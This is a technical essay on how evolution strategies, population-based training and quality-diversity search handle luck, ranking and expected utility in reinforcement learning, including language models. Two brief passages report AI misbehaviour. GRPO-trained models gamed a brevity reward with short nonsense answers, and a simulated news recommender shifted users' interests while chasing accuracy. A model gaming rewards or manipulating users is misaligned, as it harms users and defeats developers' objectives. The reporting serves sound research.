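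Dropping the standard deviation did not preserve variety by itself. The same paper reports training a model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. Pass@k fell sharply under GRPO and also under RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. In a maze task with new mazes throughout training, models trained by either method gained almost nothing from additional tries, so they solved a given maze nearly always or nearly never. MaxRL left more mazes with intermediate success rates. A capable enough model could determine the answers to all of these tasks from the prompt, so the qualification by Davis and Recht applies. The differences probably reflect how training proceeds and where it stops more than different optima.

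Group scoring can also remove a mixture that the designer asked for. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer opinion questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. The reward for an answer rose with its popularity among those people and fell with the fraction of the other sampled answers that matched it. The average reward over the group is highest when the model reproduces the human proportions.

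When each question gets two answers, both receive the same penalty for matching, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. Only the reward for popularity remains, and training moves towards always giving the most common answer. The squared error between the model's proportions and the human ones rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. Gao and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so this failure comes from the subtraction. The subtraction is harmless only when an answer's score does not depend on the rest of its group.

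Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. The penalty keeps a third of its proper weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and the share stays below half however large the group. Gao and colleagues corrected the update by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the group's average score. With this correction and two answers per question, the error fell to 0.08, and the model kept a mixture close to the human proportions. A reward for matching a distribution produces that mixture without any shared luck, much as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy does.

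## Evolution strategies

Policy gradients and group scoring compare episodes run with the same parameters, whereas an evolution strategy compares different sets of parameters. It makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original towards the copies that scored well. Because these copies compete, the method resembles natural selection more closely than REINFORCE does, so it might seem more likely to favour hedging against shared luck.

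Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could train neural networks on standard reinforcement learning tasks. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid was trained to walk in under ten minutes.

### From perturbed copies to an average

Let θ be the current parameters. In each round, the program draws n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. It runs a copy with parameters θ + σεᵢ for each of them and records the copy's return Fᵢ. The number σ sets the size of the perturbations. With step size α, the update is

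θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ.

The higher a copy's return, the more the update moves θ in the direction of that copy's perturbation. The program then discards all n copies and perturbs the new θ.

The target of this update is the average return over a neighbourhood of parameters:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

where the expectation covers both the perturbation and the luck in the episode. The derivation uses the same logarithm as the one for REINFORCE. The gradient of the log-probability of drawing the parameters θ + σε, taken with respect to θ, is ε/σ. Therefore ∇J = E[F(θ + σε) ε]/σ, and the sum in the update is an unbiased estimate of it.

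The update is linear in the returns. In the 80/20 case, let θ be the log-odds of taking the first action. A copy's expected return rises with its log-odds, so the average over copies near θ also rises with θ, and training moves towards always taking the first action. This holds even if all copies in a round share one draw. As with REINFORCE, a bad draw moves θ the wrong way only in that round, because the next round's copies all come from the updated θ.

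### Policies that tolerate perturbation

The neighbourhood average can be highest around a network that isn't itself the best available. Suppose the return equals a single parameter x up to x = 1 and is 0 beyond that. The best setting is x = 1, but half of the perturbed copies around it would score 0. The neighbourhood average is highest with the centre at 0.83 when σ = 0.1, and at 0.97 when σ = 0.01. A developer who releases the unperturbed centre gets a return of 0.83 or 0.97 instead of 1.

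In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) constructed a more extreme case, a landscape with a ring of high returns around a hole where the return is zero. With large perturbations, the centre settled in the middle of the hole because most of the perturbed copies around it landed on the ring. With very small perturbations, it stayed at the hole's edge.

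They then tested whether the preference for tolerant parameters also appears in a realistic task, controlling a simulated humanoid with networks of about 167,000 parameters. They trained the networks with three methods: an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02, the policy-gradient method TRPO, and a genetic algorithm that copied the top 5 percent of its population with small mutations. They took ten independently trained networks from each method, all with an average score of about 6,000. They measured each network's score over 1,000 trials, then made 1,000 perturbed versions of it and ran each one 100 times. The robustness score was the median perturbed version's performance divided by the original network's.

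The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust to parameter perturbations than those from either of the other methods (p < 0.01). The perturbations in the main comparison were the same size as those used in the evolution strategy's training, so the result confirms that the method optimises what its formula describes. It does not show that the networks cope better with bad luck in the environment, a possibility that Lehman and colleagues mention but leave open. TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO doesn't perturb parameters, so parameter robustness is not a reliable sign that a developer used an evolution strategy.

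The effect depends on the size of the perturbations. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) compares the evolution strategy with a method that estimates slopes from the differences between perturbed and unperturbed returns. It proves that if both use the same perturbations, their updates converge as the population grows. The contrast that Lehman and colleagues found between the two methods must therefore come mainly from how far each one perturbs the parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the evolution strategy's update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. Because this theorem concerns a limit, a developer can't use it to determine whether the perturbations in a particular run are small enough.

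A preference for tolerant parameters does not violate expected utility. The method still maximises an expected return, but the expectation is also taken over random parameters. The released network may have a lower expected return than another network, but the objective does not reward mixing a better action with a worse one to hedge against shared draws.

### What sharing a random seed does

Evolution strategies programs use random seeds both to perturb the policy and to generate chance events in the environment. Salimans and colleagues gave every worker the seeds for the other workers' perturbations, so each worker could reconstruct all the perturbed copies and only had to send out one number, its return. Sharing these seeds doesn't give the copies the same chance events in the environment.

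A developer can also run all the copies in a round with the same environment seed, so that they face the same starting position, weather or exam question. Sarkar and colleagues do this by scoring every perturbation on the same set of questions. With raw scores, sharing the seed doesn't change the average update, by the linearity argument for the basic training loop.

Exposing every copy to the same luck can also make the update less noisy. Suppose two copies differ by 1 in quality, and luck adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to each score. With separate luck, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14, much larger than the difference in quality. With the same luck, the random amounts cancel and the scores differ by exactly 1. Shared luck also has no average effect on the update to θ, because each perturbation is as likely to point one way as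 the other.

Luck that changes which copy is better, such as the shared draw in the 80/20 case, doesn't cancel. It averages out only over more rounds with new draws, as in the basic training loop.

### Ranks in place of scores

In practice, Salimans and colleagues replaced the returns with ranks before each update, which limits the influence of extreme scores and made training less likely to get stuck early. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the aim of an evolution strategy as maximising expected reward over the perturbations, and says that the rewards are normalised by ranks or in another way. However, an evolution strategy that uses ranks does not, in general, maximise expected reward.

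A copy's rank is the number of other copies it beats. If the program scales the ranks from −0.5 to 0.5, a copy's expected score is its average chance of beating another copy, minus one half. Ranking therefore rewards a copy for winning often, regardless of the margin.

Suppose a safe policy always scores 1, while a risky policy scores 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky policy averages 4, but the safe one beats it in 60 percent of comparisons. Suppose also that each copy chooses between the two at random, with its parameters setting the odds, and that a tie counts as half a win. Against an opponent that plays safe, the risky choice wins 40 percent of the time and the safe choice 50 percent. Against an opponent that takes the risk, the rates are 50 and 60 percent. The risky choice is 10 percentage points worse in both cases, so ranking pushes the population towards the safe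 policy, even though its average score is a quarter of the risky policy's.

The usual remedy is to average several episodes before ranking. If each score averages five episodes, the risky policy loses to the safe one only when all five gambles fail, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

That figure compares a policy that always gambles with one that never does, whereas an evolution strategy compares policies that differ only slightly. In a population that almost always plays safe, a copy that gambles at all will usually do so in only one of its five episodes. It then averages 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 2.8 with probability 0.4, so it still loses to the safe copies 60 percent of the time. Calculations for a large population with small perturbations show that ranking moves the policy towards safety if it starts out gambling in fewer than about 11 percent of episodes, and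 towards gambling if it starts above that.

With ranking, the policy in this example also gambles only about 94 percent of the time. When two copies have won the same number of gambles, a copy that has played safe once has an extra point and ranks higher. Ranking can thus maintain a mixture of a better and a worse action even when each copy's luck is independent, though the mixture in this example depends on ties between round payoffs. An expected-utility maximiser would choose such a mixture only if it were exactly indifferent between the two actions.

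Sharing environment seeds is harmless with raw scores, but it can make ranking choose the policy with the lower average. Suppose that on the same seed, policy P scores 1 point more than policy Q in 80 percent of cases and 10 points less in the rest, so its average is 1.2 points lower. With shared seeds, P wins 80 percent of comparisons. With separate seeds, the result also depends on how easy each policy's seed is. If an easier seed can add anywhere from 0 to 100 points, with all amounts equally likely, P wins only 49 percent of comparisons. Ranking then favours Q, as expected return does, because a 10-point deficit changes the outcome of far more comparisons than a 1-point advantage.

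Shared draws and ranks together still don't produce probability matching in the 80/20 case. Copies that took the rewarded action outrank the others by the same average margin, half the full scale, whichever action was rewarded. The first action has this advantage in 80 percent of rounds and the second in 20 percent, so the policy moves towards always taking the first.

### Win rates that cycle

A preference for the policy that wins more often can also be cyclic. Suppose policy A scores 2, 4 or 9, policy B scores 1, 6 or 8, and policy C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with equal chance. All three average 5. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs of scores, since 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three of B's scores. B also beats C in five of nine pairs, and C beats A in five of nine. No utility function over scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

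Ranks within one population can't form a cycle, because each copy receives a number and numbers have an order. In a large population where each copy's luck is independent, the average rank of a score is the share of the population's scores below it, plus half the share tied with it. This share never falls as the score rises, so it works like a utility function, and a copy's expected rank is its expected utility. Each update therefore agrees with expected utility theory, but the utility function changes with the population.

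For example, if 60 percent of the population uses B and 20 percent uses each of the other policies, the average win rates are 52 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 48 percent for C. Ranking then makes A more common. Once 60 percent of the population uses A, C has the highest win rate, and after C spreads, B has the highest. Training can keep circling even if the environment doesn't change, and the circling doesn't show up in the average return, which stays at 5.

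If every score of C falls by 0.1, C averages 4.9, but the outcome of every comparison stays the same. Ranking therefore still favours C over A just as often, although C now has the lower expected return.

A single trained policy can have a cycle if its training includes several tasks. Suppose a network sometimes chooses between A and B, sometimes between B and C, and sometimes between C and A, and the program ranks copies only against others that faced the same choice. Training then makes it choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates expected utility. More training strengthens this cycle, unlike the one that comes from rolling Gilbert and colleagues' dice too few times. If the program instead ranks all the copies together, whatever choice they faced, the ranks at any moment come from one utility function and don't reward a cycle.

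When the policies differ in expected return, averaging each score over more episodes reduces the problem, because the policy with the higher expected return then wins nearly every comparison. The risk is greatest when each score comes from only one or a few episodes.

### Use on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to search the billions of parameters in a language model, which researchers had long assumed such methods couldn't do. In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO.

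Instead of ranking the copies, Qiu and colleagues subtracted the population's mean score from each copy's score and divided by the standard deviation, much as GRPO does within a group. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares evolution strategies with GRPO, uses the same normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative margins between scores within a round, so it distorts less than ranking. But if a random draw shared by all the copies determines how much their scores differ, a rare round with large differences gets too little weight, as in GRPO's forecasting errors. The distortion is small when each score averages many questions whose random outcomes are independent, because the standard deviation then changes little from round to round.

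Sarkar and colleagues' EGGROLL method made much larger populations practical. It builds each perturbation from narrow matrices, which take little memory, so a processor can run many different copies at once. The scoring varied between their experiments, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Scale | How scores enter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 30 copies | Mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | Accuracy up 36 points on average |
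| Sarkar and colleagues, Countdown | 1,024 answers in parallel | Each question's mean subtracted, one standard deviation for all questions | 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time |
| Sarkar and colleagues, training a small language model from scratch | Up to 1,048,576 copies | Only which copy of a pair did better | 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventionally trained model (lower is better) |
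| Sarkar and colleagues, selling shares | 65,536 runs in parallel | Rank of the profit | Mean profit from about 4,700 to about 12,000 |

Using one standard deviation for all questions avoids the distortion GRPO introduces by dividing each question's rewards by their own standard deviation. Comparing pairs while ignoring the margin is as vulnerable as ranking. The small language model still did well, but it differed from the conventional one in architecture and number format and needed about 180 times as much processor time. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring.

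The share-selling experiment is the closest to the theoretical examples, because profits involve luck and the program ranked them. The mean profit rose by about 155 percent, so ranking does not always prevent a large gain in the average. The standard deviation of profits first rose to about 3,100 and then fell to about 400. Ranking may have contributed to the fall by favouring steady profits, but Sarkar and colleagues attribute it to the copies converging on one good strategy. All the training used one fixed period of trading in a single share, so any luck specific to that period affected the whole run.

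Developers may regard ranking as a technical setting to tune. When Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best settings in two cooperative games, the best they found used ranks for one game and unranked scores for the other. Anyone who wants to know what such a training run selected for would have to check this setting.

Evolution strategies have had mixed results against reinforcement learning. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both averaged 41.4 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, although the reinforcement learning figures came from an earlier paper. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to answer with short nonsense when brevity was rewarded, while those trained with the evolution strategy never did. They suggest that an exploit which works only at precise parameter values loses its advantage when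 training averages over nearby values. This explanation fits the formula for J(θ), but they did not test it directly, and the experiment had only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

In August 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reported that models trained with evolution strategies kept more variety in their answers than models trained with GRPO. The models trained with evolution strategies also improved at single answers and had higher pass@k. Sarkar and colleagues observed less variety after a similar kind of training. When they trained a model for single answers, its four attempts at a question converged on one answer, but variety increased when they trained for pass@4.

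Neither result shows that training selected for a mixture, because a mixture can remain because training never scored it. Qiu and colleagues scored each copy on its most likely answer, without random sampling. Suppose the model in the 80/20 case is trained this way, with perturbations that change the log-odds of the first answer by about 0.1. Once the log-odds reach 0.3, the first answer is the most likely one for nearly all copies, so they get the same score, and the average update is about 90 times smaller than at even odds. If the developer then deploys the model with random sampling, it gives the first answer only 57 percent of the time.

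## Population-based training

Population-based training keeps many networks learning in parallel and replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones, so whole policies multiply and die out much as organisms do. An evolution strategy instead discards its perturbed copies after every round and keeps only the updated centre. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training as a way to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings of a training run that the gradient doesn't adjust, such as the size of each update.

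In the reinforcement learning experiments, between 10 and 80 learners start with different settings, and each trains with an ordinary policy-gradient method. Every 1 to 10 million steps, a learner compares its score, the average return of its last ten episodes, with the others' scores. Under truncation selection, a learner in the bottom 20 percent replaces its weights and settings with those of a random learner from the top 20 percent. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new one, and resumes training. At the end, the program returns the learner with the highest score.

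Jaderberg and colleagues compared this with the same number of learners that kept their random initial settings. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, copying raised the best learner's average score from 93 to 106 percent of human performance. On four Atari games, it raised the score from 147 to 181 percent.

### What each loop selects

Within each learner, the gradient pushes the policy towards a higher return, as in the basic training loop. The outer loop copies weights and settings together, based only on how the learners rank when they are scored. How a learner reached its score and how far it was ahead of the others have no effect on what is copied.

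The outer loop can also use a different score from the one the inner loop's gradient optimises. For machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues chose which learners to copy by their BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches reference translations and usually can't be optimised directly with gradients. So even if the inner loop provably follows expected return, the whole procedure may select for something else.

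Copying weights matters as much as finding good settings. On four DeepMind Lab levels with 20 learners, the average score was 68 when learners copied both weights and settings, 55 when they copied only weights, 43 when they copied only settings, and 58 when they copied neither. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) trained new networks with the best schedule of settings that a population had found. This worked well for image classification but less well for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the paper suggests treating population-based methods as ways of training weights.

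Each copy inherits everything its parent has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) relates this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits that their parents acquired during life. In the 80/20 case, REINFORCE makes every learner take the first action more often, and copies inherit that change. To persist, a mixture would have to gain more from each round of copying than it loses to gradient updates between rounds.

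Copying can also repair the early commitment described above, because a run that finds the better action can overwrite one that settled on a worse action. Jaderberg and colleagues note that agents with lucky exploration spread quickly through the population. Unlike a lucky score, lucky exploration produces a lasting improvement in the weights.

### When copying winners favours variance

Suppose five of ten learners follow a safe policy that always scores 1. The other five follow a risky policy that scores 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. If every learner then copies the single best scorer, the risky policy takes over whenever at least one of its five learners scores 5. If their scores are independent, this happens about 41% of the time, even though the risky policy has the lower average.

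If the five risky learners draw separately, at least one scores 5 in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of rounds. Copying in proportion to average scores would give the risky policy only a third of the copies. If all five risky learners share one draw, they succeed or fail together, so a risky learner comes first in only 10 percent of rounds. With 40 learners, half of them risky, the figure rises to 88 percent for separate draws but stays at 10 percent for a shared draw.

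Shared luck, which makes hedging pay in a growing lineage, therefore weakens selection for risk here.

Truncation selection favors high variance less strongly, because it also replaces learners with low scores. In the ten-learner example, overwriting the bottom two with copies of the top two reduces the expected number of risky learners from 5 to about 3.5 with separate draws and 3.4 with a shared draw. In a large population, a policy's expected number of copies after each round is one, plus its chance of scoring in the top fifth, minus its chance of scoring in the bottom fifth. Higher variance usually raises both chances, and the two effects can cancel if the scores are symmetric.

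A risky policy can spread faster than a safe one with a higher average score when other learners fill the bottom of the ranking. Suppose that in a large population 20 percent of the learners have collapsed and score below zero. Another 40 percent follow a safe policy that always scores 1, and the remaining 40 percent follow a risky policy that scores 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.9. With separate draws, the risky winners make up 12 percent of the population, and all of them reach the top fifth. The collapsed learners occupy the whole bottom fifth, so the risky losers survive. After one round, the risky policy has grown from 40 to 52 percent of the population and the safe one from 40 to 48. If all the risky learners share one draw, the risky policy averages 46 percent after the round and the safe one 54. Collapsed learners are a realistic assumption, because in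 the Atari experiments Jaderberg and colleagues saw scores drop sharply after changes of settings, even late in training.

A milder rule produces the same reversal. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a version in which learners copy others in proportion to e raised to the score. Suppose every learner copies in every round, and the choice is again between a sure 1 and a 10 percent chance of 5. With separate draws, the risky policy wins because its number of copies grows by a factor proportional to 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9, or about 15.7, compared with e, or about 2.7, for the safe policy. With a shared draw, the logarithm of the factor is the score itself, so long-run growth depends on the average score. The safe policy then wins, since its average is 1 and the risky policy's is 0.5.

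A preference for variance is by itself compatible with expected utility, since an agent with a convex utility function has it too. But preferring a private gamble to a shared one with the same odds, as in Robson's model of natural selection, violates expected utility.

Copying can slightly penalise variance. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) cites John Gillespie's result that in a population of N individuals, variance in offspring number lowers a type's effective fitness by the variance divided by N. This penalty applies where success is proportional to the payoff. Copying favours variance when its rules give extra weight to the highest scores.

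### What more episodes can fix

With scores averaged over ten episodes, as Jaderberg and colleagues did, one of the five risky learners in the first example still scores strictly higher than the safe ones in about 30 percent of rounds. With 100 episodes, this happens in less than 1 percent. But if a single draw lasts for the whole scoring round, every episode repeats it, and the risky learners come first in 10 percent of rounds however many episodes the program averages.

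Jaderberg and colleagues also used a statistical test in which a learner copies another only if the other's last ten returns are significantly higher than its own. At the usual 5 percent level, a risky learner would need six wins in ten episodes to replace a safe one, which happens about once in 7,000 attempts. The test doesn't protect against luck that lasts the whole round, because ten identical scores of 5 look like overwhelming evidence that the risky learner is better.

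Stricter selection makes the problem worse. *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection* (2025), a mathematical study of populations that reproduce and compete, describes a regime of "selection of the luckiest", in which noise rather than fitness determines who survives because selection is too strict for the amount of noise in the scores. The same weakness affects the final choice of the highest-scoring learner, which is covered in the later section on choosing a model to release.

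### Why truncation does not produce matching

In the 80/20 case, suppose every learner faces the same state throughout a scoring round. Half of a large population always takes the first action, and the other half follows the 80/20 mixture. The program scores each learner on many episodes, so learners that always take the first action score 1 in rounds where that action is rewarded and 0 in rounds where it isn't, while those following the mixture score about 0.8 and 0.2.

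The mixture wins in nature under these conditions, but under truncation selection it loses about 98 percent of the time, typically within five rounds. The pure policy ranks higher in four rounds out of five and loses at most a fifth of the population's places in a bad round. When the pure policy holds half the places, at least 60 percent of its copies survive a bad round, far more than the 25 percent above which hedging no longer helps in the earlier model. Once every learner follows the pure policy, a bad round does no damage, because all the scores fall together and the number of learners stays fixed.

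The exponential rule leaves more room for hedging, but only if the program scores each learner on a single episode. With a reward of 1, a wrong choice then produces e⁻¹, or 37 percent, as many copies as a right one, so a lineage grows fastest if all its learners take the first action. With a reward of 2, the figure drops to 14 percent, and the lineage grows fastest if 89 percent of its learners take the first action. If the program instead averages each learner's score over many episodes, hedging has no advantage at any reward size, because a mixed policy's score falls between those of the pure policies and the logarithm of its growth factor rises linearly with how often it takes the first action.

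### How far ahead copying looks

The interval between rounds of copying gives the outer loop its own time horizon. Copying can remove a setting whose benefits would appear only after the next comparison.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, studied this with the learning rate, which sets the size of updates. Lowering it usually raises accuracy at once, but lowering it too early limits how much a network can still learn. Suppose one network lowers its rate and gains 4 points of accuracy immediately but nothing more, while another waits and gains 1 point per round. The network that waits would be ahead after five rounds, but population-based training may overwrite it after comparing the two in the first round.

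Five experiments each trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Every 2,400 steps, the bottom quarter copied the top quarter. The populations cut the learning rate too early and reached a test accuracy of 70.9 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for a search based on a schedule that experts had tuned by hand.

Their remedy divides the learners into groups. One group still competes on current accuracy. The program judges learners in the other groups by how quickly copies of their weights improve when trained with the settings of a more short-sighted group. This raised accuracy to 76.1 percent, matching the hand-tuned schedule. In two simulated walking tasks, the method also learned faster and reached higher returns than ordinary population-based training.

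This result does not depend on chance. The selected setting has a lower final score even if every evaluation is exact, so more episodes would not help. The learners' scores differ because they are judged too soon, and no choice among gambles is involved, so the result is not evidence for or against expected utility.

An outer loop can also optimize over a longer horizon than the inner loop. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) adapted the prisoner's dilemma into a test in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward but lowers the next reward by 1. The researchers used REINFORCE to train agents to maximize only the current reward. The agents should therefore have learned to defect, and without an outer loop they almost always did.

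The researchers then added population-based training, scoring each learner by its reward on the last step before copying. In large populations with short intervals between copying, many agents learned to cooperate, because always cooperating maximizes the expected score. If an agent cooperates with probability c at every step, its previous action adds an average of c to its reward, its current action subtracts an average of c/2, and a constant 1/2 is also subtracted. The expected score is therefore c/2 − 1/2, which is highest when c = 1. REINFORCE treats the previous action as fixed, so it responds only to the reward lost by cooperating now. Copying, however, compares whole policies, and a policy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raised its score.

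This mechanism worked even when copying happened after every step. To separate its effect from that of the longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced copying with a second REINFORCE loop that added up rewards over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

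A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefits the next learner to arrive. With context swapping, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 cooperated almost as rarely as agents without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 that copied after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Results were less encouraging in a simulated news recommender, where networks learned to predict which article a user would click. The articles they placed first changed both users' interests and who kept using the service. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, copying the most accurate networks improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed the users more, except among networks with less than 60 percent accuracy, where it changed them less. Context swapping had no significant effect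 on how much users changed, and Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable once the copies of the environment have diverged.

These experiments show that an outer loop can select behaviour that the inner objective penalises, but not that it selects against expected utility. In the dilemma, always cooperating has a higher expected return over time than any other policy, including every mixture, so an expected-return maximiser that counted later rewards would choose it. If an agent cooperates only some of the time, the gradient and the copying may be pushing its policy in opposite directions, which would produce a mixture without any hedging.

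### Population methods for language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that the method has seen little use in post-training language models. They trained eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 or 9 billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and tasks that require tools. Their rule for changing a copy is more cautious than the original because scores on small validation sets are noisy. Only copies in the bottom quarter can be changed. If one of these trails the best copy by a moderate margin, the program alters its settings. The program overwrites it only if the gap exceeds a second, larger threshold.

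The table gives accuracy on separate test puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training. Copying decisions were never based on these puzzles, so a lucky validation score could not directly inflate the results.

| Starting settings | Method | All eight learners | Best on validation | Worst on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
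| Well tuned | Copying and altered settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.1% | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| Poor | Copying and altered settings | 76.4% | 76.7% | 75.8% |

With good settings, copying hardly improved the best learner but brought the others up to its level. With poor settings, it mainly kept runs from deteriorating. Copying seems to have selected for policies that worked. None of the results suggests a preference for risk, but Xu and colleagues did not test for one.

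The settings include the training algorithm, either RLOO or GSPO, which compares groups of answers as GRPO does. Copying can therefore change the objective the gradient follows, though both algorithms remained in use throughout the puzzle run. The program can also copy from up to ten saved checkpoints whose recorded scores match or exceed the current best. This lets a discarded policy return, which weakens the case for hedging. But a checkpoint keeps the score it received when saved, so one lucky evaluation can keep it available for copying.

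Other recent methods use populations differently. Xu and colleagues describe PopuLoRA (2026), which trains separate populations of teachers and students together. They also describe methods that evolve the weights of language models without gradients. Each method's scoring and copying rules would need to be checked separately.

### Whether there are enough rounds

Growth-rate effects require repeated copying. The training lengths and intervals that Jaderberg and colleagues report give each learner between 25 and 250 opportunities to copy in an Atari run, and 200 in a translation run. The walking experiments by Dalibard and Jaderberg had 100. For a large lineage growing as in the 80/20 model, that many opportunities would be enough to remove large departures from the best mixture, but not departures of about a percentage point.

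But the theory concerns large lineages, and these populations have only 8 to 80 learners. If scores were pure luck and each round replaced the bottom fifth of 40 learners with copies from the top fifth, all the learners would descend from a single founder after about 130 rounds on average. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two populations and found that in each, all the final agents descended from one initial agent. Chance could easily eliminate a small growth advantage this way. Rare shared events may also never occur during training. A bad draw that comes once in 100 rounds on average is absent from 37 percent of 100-round runs.

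Hedging therefore faces larger obstacles than the number of rounds. Gradient training changes each policy between rounds, truncation limits the losses from a bad draw, and averaging over episodes removes the benefit of mixing within a learner. A developer has more reason to check for lucky scores and for consequences that become visible over the copying interval than for hedging, since either can affect selection within a few rounds.

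## Quality-diversity search and archives of agents

In population-based training, copies of one learner can take over the population. Quality-diversity methods prevent this by keeping a large collection of policies that behave differently. A developer who finds this mixture of policies at the end of a search could easily mistake it for hedging against chance events that affect them all.

The best-known of these methods is MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with the example of designing a fast robot. The user chooses a score, here speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into intervals gives a grid of cells, one of which might hold tall, light robots. The program creates some random designs, places each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the fastest design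 in each cell. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its design with a small random change.
2. Measure the new design's features and speed.
3. Put the new design in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant is slower. A slower occupant is discarded.

The occupant of a cell is its *elite*, and all the elites together form the *archive*.

An older method, novelty search, ignores the score and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The search stops when a candidate happens to solve the task. Mouret and Clune note that this can work better than pursuing the score when the route to a good solution leads through bad ones, but works poorly when there are very many ways to behave differently.

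### Why the archive is diverse

Suppose a developer runs MAP-Elites on the 80/20 choice and sorts policies into ten cells only by how often they take the first action. If the scores are accurate, the best policy in each cell is the one that takes the first action most often, so the archive ends up with policies that take it about 10, 20, 30 percent of the time, and so on up to 100. It would contain the same ten policies if the first action earned the reward in 99 percent of rounds, although the best mixture for a growing lineage would then be 99 to 1. It would also contain them if each candidate's outcomes were drawn independently of the others', in which case hedging would have no value.

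The archive is diverse because the rules reserve a cell for each kind of behaviour. More successful policies don't get more offspring either, because the program picks parents at random from the occupied cells. The policy that earns the reward 26 percent of the time is as likely to be picked as the one that earns it 80 percent of the time.

Within a cell, only the score determines which policies are kept. If the cells were defined by a feature unrelated to the choice, such as answer length, and the scores were accurate, every cell would fill with policies that always take the first action.

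### Lucky elites

MAP-Elites normally evaluates each candidate once, and the scores are often inaccurate. An elite keeps its recorded score until another candidate beats it, so a lucky score can keep a mediocre policy in the archive for a long time. Suppose 100 equally good candidates compete for one cell, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is on average 2.5 too high. A new candidate that is truly better by 1 has about an 8 percent chance of replacing it. After 1,000 candidates, that chance is below 2 percent.

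This also changes how the search treats risk. In the earlier example, one policy always scores 1 and the other scores 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. In population-based training with a shared draw, the risky policy won only 10 percent of rounds, because the program scored every learner again each time. A MAP-Elites archive keeps the 5 on record, so the risky policy needs only one good round to win, and sharing the draw only delays that win. The chance of at least one good round in 44 is 99 percent.

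If the program tests endless near-copies of each policy, the policy with the highest possible score wins, however unlikely that score is. No expected-utility maximiser chooses this way, because one that prefers 3 to 1 will take a sure 3 over a gamble that gives 5 with a small enough probability and 1 otherwise. Noisy archives can therefore select for violations of expected utility, but this is unrelated to hedging, and accurate scores would remove it.

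In the 80/20 case, a single evaluation scores 1 or 0, and no later candidate can beat a 1. If every cell initially receives candidates for both actions and all of them share one draw, that draw rewards the second, worse action in one run out of five. For the rest of such a run, every cell keeps a policy that takes that action.

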